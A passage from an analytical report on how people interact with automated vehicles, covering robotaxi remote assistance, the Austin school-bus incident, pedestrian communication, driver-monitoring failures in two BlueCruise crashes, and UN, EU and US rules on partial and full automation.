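| Are drivers tense or under strain? | Heart rate, skin conductance, EEG | Whether the car is the cause |
| Do drivers know how well the car performs? | Forecast success rate minus measured success rate, in the same conditions | Whether they use that knowledge |
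| Does trust follow changes in capability? | Trust ratings in several conditions with known performance | Whether the overall level is right |
| Do drivers rely on the car at the right moments? | Over-reliance and under-reliance rates | Whether errors come from trust, awareness or slow reactions |

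## Remote assistants, passengers and other road users

At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to supervise the driving or be ready to take over. But a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, still depends on people. Remote assistants help when its software cannot interpret a scene, passengers decide whether to get in, and pedestrians and other drivers have to predict what it will do. The four conditions apply differently to each group.

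| Condition | Remote assistant | Passenger | People outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual predictability | Needed: what will the vehicle do with the answer? | Useful for comfort | Needed in both directions |
| Directability | Needed, within limits the software sets | Destination and stopping only | Mostly absent, except for police and the like |
| Shared situation awareness | Needed for the question at hand | Mostly not needed | Needed only on who goes first |
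| Calibrated trust | Needed on both sides | Matters when choosing whether to ride | Matters when stepping out or pulling out |

### Remote driving and remote assistance

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a mobile network. A remote assistant only supplies information or advice, and the vehicle's software keeps driving.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how they use remote assistants. Aurora replied that its assistants cannot drive its trucks, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional replied that its vehicle stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The software then checks that the manoeuvre is safe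 before starting it. This is close to the approval procedure that Walch and colleagues tested with drivers, except that the person answering is outside the vehicle.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, staff can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph to move it out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped vehicle to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

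*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the answers. The delays below are one-way transmission times and exclude the time a person needs to think.

| Operator | Remote driving | Transmission delay | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Shifts of about 9 hours |
| Tesla | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work |
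| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms | Not disclosed |

The Senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A vehicle travels 4.2 metres in that time at 50 km/h, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. The office's claim that delays are also a serious risk for remote assistance is less convincing, because an assistant takes several seconds to read a scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second on the network adds little. The bigger risk is that the scene changes during those seconds, and that risk would remain even with a perfect connection.

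### How often the staff help

None of the seven operators disclosed how often its staff help, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants take the next request from a common pool rather than watching particular vehicles.

Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or just under two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. This is an upper limit on the help given per ride, because it includes idle time and other work, such as dealing with the police after a collision. But two minutes is enough for several short answers, so given these figures, help could be either rare or routine. Waymo also told Markey in its letter that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

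A total count of requests would not be very informative anyway, because some of Waymo's requests concern whether the cabin is clean and others concern a path around an obstacle. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would be a much better measure of how much the vehicle depends on people.

The kind of help vehicles need is also changing. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 6% because the vehicles had become better at avoiding such obstacles. Bainbridge's argument about automation suggests that the remaining requests will tend to be harder, though Motional did not describe them.

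### One request, from question to action

The best-documented request ended with an automated vehicle passing a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives preliminary findings on the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

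1. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, so Texas law required traffic to stop.
2. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop.
3. Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo vehicle sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo vehicle.
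6. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same.

The robotaxi had stopped correctly, but a person's answer set it moving again, and it made an illegal manoeuvre. Five human drivers around it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence. Waymo's overseas assistants, about half of the total, hold Philippine licences, but this assistant worked in Michigan. The passing cars may have made the scene look ordinary, or the images may not have shown the signals clearly.

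Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes vehicles that stopped for a bus and set off again before it had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025, but International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents behind a new federal investigation happened after that date. The regulator opened the investigation, which covers 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. A software update cannot correct a remote assistant's wrong answer unless it also lets the vehicle handle the situation without the assistant.

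### Who has the final say

All seven operators told Markey that their software would not act on dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on that assurance. It is more credible for some kinds of advice than for others.

Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested path because its sensors showed a cyclist about to enter it. In Austin, the vehicle sent the question because its software had not determined whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The vehicle's final authority protects against a remote assistant's mistake only if the vehicle has independent evidence of the mistake.

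Here too, the vehicle could apply a stricter check to instructions to proceed, for instance by waiting for a second assistant to confirm that a school bus's signals are off. If each assistant wrongly answered one such question in 100 (an invented rate), and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both would be looking at the same images. The second check would also block traffic for a few more seconds.

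In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer Philip Koopman (2026) rejects the industry's distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. He is right that the two need testing together, since a one-word answer determined what the vehicle did in Austin. The distinction is still useful to engineers, because a lost connection is an emergency for a vehicle that someone is steering remotely, but a vehicle that only receives advice can pull over by itself.

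*Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an essay by the law professor Matthew Wansley, who adds fatigue and surges in requests to the list of risks. If a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city and 600 vehicles requested help at once, 70 assistants taking 20 seconds per request would need about three minutes to clear the queue. Meanwhile, the waiting vehicles might block ambulances.

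The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications and for transmission delays, and would require operators to report more. In Washington, DC, a revised bill from November 2026 would let the city limit remote operators' hours and set how many vehicles each may serve (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A fixed ratio of vehicles to operators suits staff who watch particular vehicles, but for a common pool of staff, a limit on waiting time during a surge would address the problem more directly.

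### What remote staff know about the scene

Unlike a supervising driver, who may lose track of the traffic, a remote assistant has not been following it before a request arrives. The assistant cannot feel the vehicle move and sees only what the cameras show. In Klein and colleagues' terms for common ground, the assistant has training and a view of the current situation but may know nothing of what has happened so far. Replaying the ten seconds before the request would supply some of that history but would also delay the answer.

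Research on remote awareness has looked more at continuous monitoring. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (October 2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues had 18 students and research staff monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone. In each trial, a tone sounded after about ten seconds of uneventful travel, and up to three other vehicles then converged on the participant's vehicle at 15 m/s. They could come from eight positions around the car, or 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

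Participants watched four camera views, wore a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or did both. When they had only the vest, the screens were off. After each trial, they rated their awareness on SART, where a more demanding situation lowers the score. They also rated their workload.

| | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
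| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Cameras and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Awareness ratings were lower and workload was higher with the drone than with the car. Both vest conditions produced higher awareness ratings than cameras alone. There was no detectable change in workload between the vest conditions and cameras alone (*p* = 0.46), but a small change could easily go undetected in a sample of 18.

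Surprisingly, people with blank screens felt more aware than people with four camera views. In both the car and the drone trials, more than half of this gain came from rating the situation as less demanding, which does not mean they knew more about it. Understanding was significantly higher with the cameras and vest together (*p* = 0.009) but not with the vest alone (*p* = 0.09), so the evidence is better for the combination.

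Participants also reported how many hazards there were and where they came from, but the study's outcome measures were all self-ratings. The vest's vibrations were always correct because the simulator controlled the hazards, whereas a real vehicle would send no vibration in a silent failure. A tone also announced every hazard after ten seconds, so the experiment left out the hours of waiting that make monitoring difficult.

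### What passengers need to know

A robotaxi passenger does not have to watch the road and cannot correct the steering. Directability is limited to changing the destination, ending the ride and calling for help. Tesla's passengers, for example, can talk to remote staff over an audio link. Trust still affects whether passengers get in and how relaxed they feel, but it no longer determines how closely someone supervises the car.

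In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) argues that what a vehicle communicates should depend on the person and the situation. The dissertation combines three studies, which Kaufman and his colleagues also published separately.

The first study used a race car in a full-motion simulator to test how explanations help people learn. Forty-one novices drove, watched an AI coach drive, and drove again. They were split into four groups that received different explanations. All the explanations covered what the coach was doing, and some also covered why. They were either entirely spoken or partly shown as a racing line projected onto the track. Coaching improved the novices' driving, but how much depended on the type of information and how the coach presented it. Some participants found the explanations overwhelming, which is the finding most relevant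 to passengers, since they do not need to learn to drive the route.

The second study, which is closer to an ordinary ride, gave 232 participants simulated drives in which the vehicle was sometimes wrong when it explained what it was doing or why. To take an invented example, it might say it was slowing for a red light when it was slowing for a cyclist. Errors made people less comfortable relying on the vehicle, less satisfied with the explanations and less confident in its driving ability, even though it drove identically. The effect was larger when the situation seemed more dangerous.

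Whether this loss of confidence was justified depends on how the vehicle produces its explanations. If the same software detects objects for both the driving and the explanation, mistaking a cyclist for a red light is a worrying sign about the driving. If a separate program writes the text, the driving may be fine. Passengers cannot tell which design the vehicle uses, so unreliable explanations can make them distrust a vehicle that drives well, and fluent explanations can make them trust one that drives badly.

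In the third study, 1,457 young adults answered a survey about their personality, driving, experience and attitudes. Kaufman's group trained machine-learning models to distinguish people with high trust in automated vehicles from those with low trust, then estimated how much each answer contributed to the predictions. The strongest predictors included the risks and benefits people saw in the vehicles, whether they thought the technology was feasible and usable, their trust in institutions and their previous experience. Personality and most aspects of driving style contributed little.

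It is unclear how much designers can do with this finding. Believing that automated vehicles prevent crashes is close to trusting them, so one attitude may predict the other without causing it. The researchers also trained some models on only the answers about risks and benefits, and others on everything else. This separates the predictors statistically, but only an experiment could show whether changing people's beliefs about the risks changes their trust.

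### How people outside read a vehicle's motion

A pedestrian at a crossing mostly needs to know whether the vehicle will stop. In traffic, people rely heavily on distance, speed and braking to judge this, though they often say that they look for eye contact with the driver. In 2021, Yee Mun Lee and colleagues reported that hand gestures, flashing headlights and horns were rare in 701 interactions between drivers and pedestrians at six places in three European countries. An automated vehicle can therefore communicate a great deal without a visible driver.

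A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from a crossing, can stop at the crossing if it brakes immediately at a steady 2.4 m/s². After one second, it has already slowed to about 41 km/h. If it waits 1.5 seconds before braking, it needs about 5 m/s² to stop in time, and during the wait the pedestrian can't distinguish it from a vehicle that isn't going to stop. Braking early lets the pedestrian see sooner that the vehicle is stopping, which makes it legible in Dragan and colleagues' sense.

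Drivers also judge what a vehicle will do from how it moves. A vehicle that edges forward at a junction seems about to go, and one that hangs back from the car in front seems to be letting someone in. A cautious robotaxi can give both impressions by accident. For instance, when it creeps forward to give its sensors a better view, another driver may wait for it to go while it is also waiting.

The vehicle also has to predict what people will do. A pedestrian who stops at the kerb to read a message looks much like one who is waiting to cross, and the vehicle cannot ask which it is.

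### What external displays add

An external display is a light strip, symbol or text on the outside of a vehicle that shows what the vehicle is doing or about to do. It can help most just before braking becomes visible. In a 2019 virtual-reality experiment with 28 participants, Koen de Clercq and colleagues found that people felt safe to cross for more of the time when a yielding vehicle had a display than when it had none.

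That is an improvement only when the display is right. In a 2022 pedestrian simulator study, Anees Kaleefathullah and colleagues let people get used to a display that reliably showed when a vehicle would yield, then showed the same signal on a vehicle that did not yield. Some participants relied on the display and stepped out. Drivers with an uncertainty display face the same problem in a silent failure, but pedestrians don't have a car to protect them.

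The wording of a display also matters. A vehicle cannot safely tell pedestrians to "Walk", because it does not control the traffic in the next lane and two pedestrians may both think the message is for them. "Stopping" is safer because it describes only what the vehicle is doing. People who are blind or looking the other way will not see a display, so it works better as an addition to early braking than as a substitute.

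### Whether drivers cooperate with automated vehicles

Merging and turning often depend on another driver making room. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2026), a meta-analysis presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, combined 32 results from 24 articles with 5,778 participants. People drove somewhat less cooperatively with automated vehicles than with human-driven ones (Hedges' *g* = −0.19, 95% CI −0.31 to −0.07).

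Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so this gap is about a fifth of one. If driving behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver facing an automated vehicle would be less cooperative than a randomly chosen driver facing a human about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Most drivers evidently do not take advantage of robotaxis, though a small difference can add up for a vehicle that merges hundreds of times a day.

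More recent studies found more cooperation. This may be because drivers are getting used to automated vehicles or because newer studies differ from older ones in some other way, and comparing studies cannot show which. The type of data collection made no significant difference, but the researchers still list realism among the field's unresolved problems.

One possible reason for the gap is that drivers expect an automated vehicle to brake whatever they do, and know that nobody inside will be offended. Making the vehicle more assertive might lead drivers to give it more room, but would also make collisions more likely whenever it misjudged a driver. A safer first step is to correct its predictions, because software trained only on how people treat other human drivers will slightly overestimate how often they will let an automated vehicle in. The software could also adjust to each driver's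 behaviour, as the simulated trucks did with their human leader, but at a junction it has only a few seconds to do so.

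## Partial automation on public roads and the rules for it

Robotaxis serve a limited number of cities, but Level 2 systems are now common. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports that about 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had one. Owners supervise these systems for months with no experimenter watching, which is a harder test of the four conditions than a 20-minute simulator drive.

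### What drivers do over a month

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car measured the turning force on the steering wheel to infer whether the driver was holding it. If it detected no force for too long, it showed a message and a flashing blue light on the screen, then added one tone, and later two. At the last stage, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

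The drivers covered more than 19,300 km with the system and triggered 3,858 reminders (Malay Mail, 2024), or about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Over the month, they responded faster and fewer reminders escalated. But they also spent more time looking away and doing other things, and triggered more first-stage reminders.

These drivers had learned to predict the reminders and did other things between them. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that its customers were becoming more attentive. The sample was only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. Tesla also did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor Autopilot drivers in these cars.

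The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran a similar study of Volvo's Pilot Assist with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study had 29 drivers in three groups. One group used the standard software, one had better lane centring and one had better attention reminders, according to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. The first two groups were distracted more often in the second half of the month than in the first. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the group with better reminders did not become more distracted, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. The researchers could not say whether the software caused the differences between groups.

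*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do something unrelated to driving when partial automation was on. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that gave drivers another task only when the automation was on, so such studies do not explain the increase. However, the unrelated activities included talking to a passenger and using the radio, which are less worrying than texting.

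They found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving. Automation may still change workload for some drivers, since some of the earlier studies found a decrease, some no change and one an increase. Two effects may also cancel out in the average, if steering less makes the job easier and watching the automation makes it harder. The result doesn't fit well with the common idea that drivers pick up their phones because supervising leaves them with too little to do.

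Drivers are partly aware of the change in their own behaviour. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, a survey of people who use such systems, 79% said they always monitor the road when driving manually, and 62% said they do so with the automation on. Both figures are probably too high, since few people like to admit that they don't watch the road.

### San Antonio: a stopped car on a straight road

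NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) provides the best evidence on how supervision fails. It covers two crashes, each involving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. When these cars were built, the system warned drivers who looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the count.

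On the night of 24 February 2024, one of these cars, a Ford, was doing 75 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver, who had been drinking heavily, died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead had just changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

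The car's cruise control would not have slowed down even if it had detected the Honda. Ford had designed it to ignore, at speeds above 65 mph, vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford reasoned that at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and that braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function, and Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at night and at such a speed.

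At 75 mph, then, the driver was the only one likely to respond to a stopped car. The dashboard showed that hands-free mode was on, but it does not seem to have shown anything that would have told him this. He had received two warnings for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The monitor's log covers the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 |
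| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, and the monitor still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He had been following directions to a charging station. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he insisted that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

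A warning in those last seconds could have helped if it came early enough. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², stopping from 75 mph takes about 120 metres, which the car covers in 3.6 seconds at that speed. To stop in time, the driver would have had to recognise the Honda before the second of his three glances at the road. Otherwise, he would have had to swerve.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward and a phone in the way

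Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai in a roadworks zone in Philadelphia. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both men died. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08.

The monitor recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before impact. But a picture its camera took two seconds before impact showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there. That car's monitor recorded each look at the phone as a look at the road.

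| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle showed | Hands-free mode on; the driver recalled no alerts | Hands-free mode on; the software requested a collision warning at most 0.2 s before impact |
| What the driver probably expected | That the car would cope while he read the screen | That the car would cope while she used her phone |
| What monitoring detected | Two long looks away, then an "attentive" driver | One long look away, then eyes on the windscreen |
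| What intervention was possible | Braking or changing lane, with a clear view for 12 s | Braking or steering, with a view of at most about 5 s, or nearly 8 s at the speed limit |

The pedals and steering wheel would have worked at any moment in either crash, so directability did not fail. Mutual predictability failed in both directions, because the monitor misread the drivers and the drivers seem to have misjudged how the car would respond to a stopped vehicle. Driver and car also shared almost no awareness of the obstacle. In Philadelphia, the car's software first registered the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact.

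The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance, a failure of calibrated trust. The evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash. The Philadelphia driver was so drunk that she might well have crashed in any car, and the investigators never interviewed her or established how well she knew the system. They nevertheless concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash. That may be true of the basic rule that drivers must watch the road, but a driver can know that rule without knowing that, above 65 mph, the cruise control does not respond to stopped cars.

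Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reports. This defence is weak because the NTSB was criticising what Ford had designed the car to do. Ford also said it would seriously consider the recommendations, which include counting repeated short glances, distinguishing between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone in front of it, and keeping emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The Philadelphia driver is charged with drunk-driving homicide, and the case had no trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday.

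Ford's monitor was still better than earlier ones. Before the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

### The UN and European rules

Most countries outside North America that approve cars before sale, including those of the European Union, rely on United Nations vehicle regulations. Under an older one, Regulation 79, the car has to monitor only the driver's hands. According to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, it must give a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, give a sound or vibration after 15 more, and switch the automation off 30 seconds after that. A car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres in the minute between the driver letting go and the automation switching off.

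UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which are Level 2. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, using gaze as well as hands, and escalate its warnings if the driver is not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop. The driver must be able to override the system, and manufacturers may not mislead customers about what it can do.

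UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, then up to 130 km/h from 2023. The driver must be in the seat and belted, and the car must check for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or using the controls. After a takeover request, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds before the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Amendments to both regulations were on the UN forum's agenda in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union.

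At the same meeting, the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The one that will become Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026, although news stories often describe the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

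Under the new framework, a manufacturer must run a safety management system and make a documented case that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel global regulation that also requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in service. These rules are for systems that perform the whole driving task, so they would not have applied to BlueCruise. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology" in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

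The European Union separately requires a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, both in manual driving and with partial automation. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026.

### What the United States requires

The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems or for the driver monitoring in them. The NTSB can only recommend such rules, while NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can make them. NHTSA's defects office opened its own investigation of BlueCruise, according to WardsAuto.

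By September 2029, an NHTSA rule will require most new cars to brake automatically to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, both by day and at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, and the rule doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. Braking too late to prevent a crash can still save lives, though. The NTSB gives the example of a car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking at the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph. It would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to crash data the NTSB cites, this would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76% to under 1%.

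Congress also told the transport department to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. Such technology might have stopped the Philadelphia driver, but the department missed the deadline.

### What the consumer tests add

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars safety stars, goes further than US law by requiring eye tracking for its top rating. Its criteria require more than Ford's system provided.

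| | Ford's monitor in the crashes | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Logged as looking at the road | The car must detect it |

None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset the Euro NCAP count. Nobody knows how long he looked at the road before the log begins, so it is unclear whether a warning would have come in time.

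Euro NCAP also tests, at speeds up to 130 km/h, whether cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle. The IIHS rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems. Its testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects something shaped like a phone in the driver's hand, and whether a weight hung on the steering wheel registers as the driver's hands. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, also publishes ratings and has disagreed with the IIHS about some cars.

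| Condition | What the rules and tests check | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual predictability | Regulations 157 and 171: the car shows whether the system is on and monitors the driver. EU rule, Euro NCAP, IIHS: the car detects a driver who looks away | Whether drivers know which hazards the car will ignore |
| Directability | Regulations 157 and 171: the driver can override the system | Whether drivers still do so in time after an hour of uneventful supervision |
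| Shared situation awareness | Regulation 157: a takeover request at the system's limits | What the driver understands after looking up, and anything the software has missed |
| Calibrated trust | Regulation 171: no misleading descriptions | Whether drivers rely on the car less where it performs worse |

The last gap matters because drivers' expectations vary widely. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across manufacturers.

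Calibration would not be hard to test. Testers could lend a car to ordinary drivers for a month, ask them whether it would slow down by itself for a stopped vehicle at 50 mph and at 75 mph, and compare their answers with what the car does on a track. For the Fords in these crashes, the right answers were "probably" at 50 mph and "no" at 75 mph. A driver who gave the same answer for both speeds would have shown poor resolution, even if the camera had rated them as attentive. The length of the loan would matter because the Tesla drivers behaved differently by the end of their month.

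### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

There is good evidence that automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings prevent some kinds of crash. Mueller and colleagues caution against assuming the same of partial automation, which they class as a convenience feature. Cars usually have partial automation and these crash prevention features together, so a low crash rate doesn't show which of them caused it.

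According to Tesla, its cars travel much further between crashes with Autopilot on than the average American car does. The comparison is misleading because people mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. In an invented example, cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on other roads, and automation makes no difference. If 90% of automated miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the automated rate is 1.3 crashes per million miles and the manual rate is 3.1. The automated rate is 58% lower solely because of the mix of roads. When Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's real figures for road type in a 2021 analysis, most of the apparent advantage disappeared.

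Insurance and crash records allow a fairer comparison between similar cars with and without the feature. In 2024, the IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute looked at Nissan and BMW models and found little sign that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what the other safety features did. Nissans with the system crashed less often, even on slower roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so something else about those cars was probably responsible. A small benefit or harm could still have gone undetected.

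Federal crash reports can't settle the question either. Manufacturers have to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems, but only if they hear about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. The reports also don't include the number of miles driven with the automation on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. The NTSB asked NHTSA to collect that mileage in 2017, and closed the request in 2026 as "unacceptable action".
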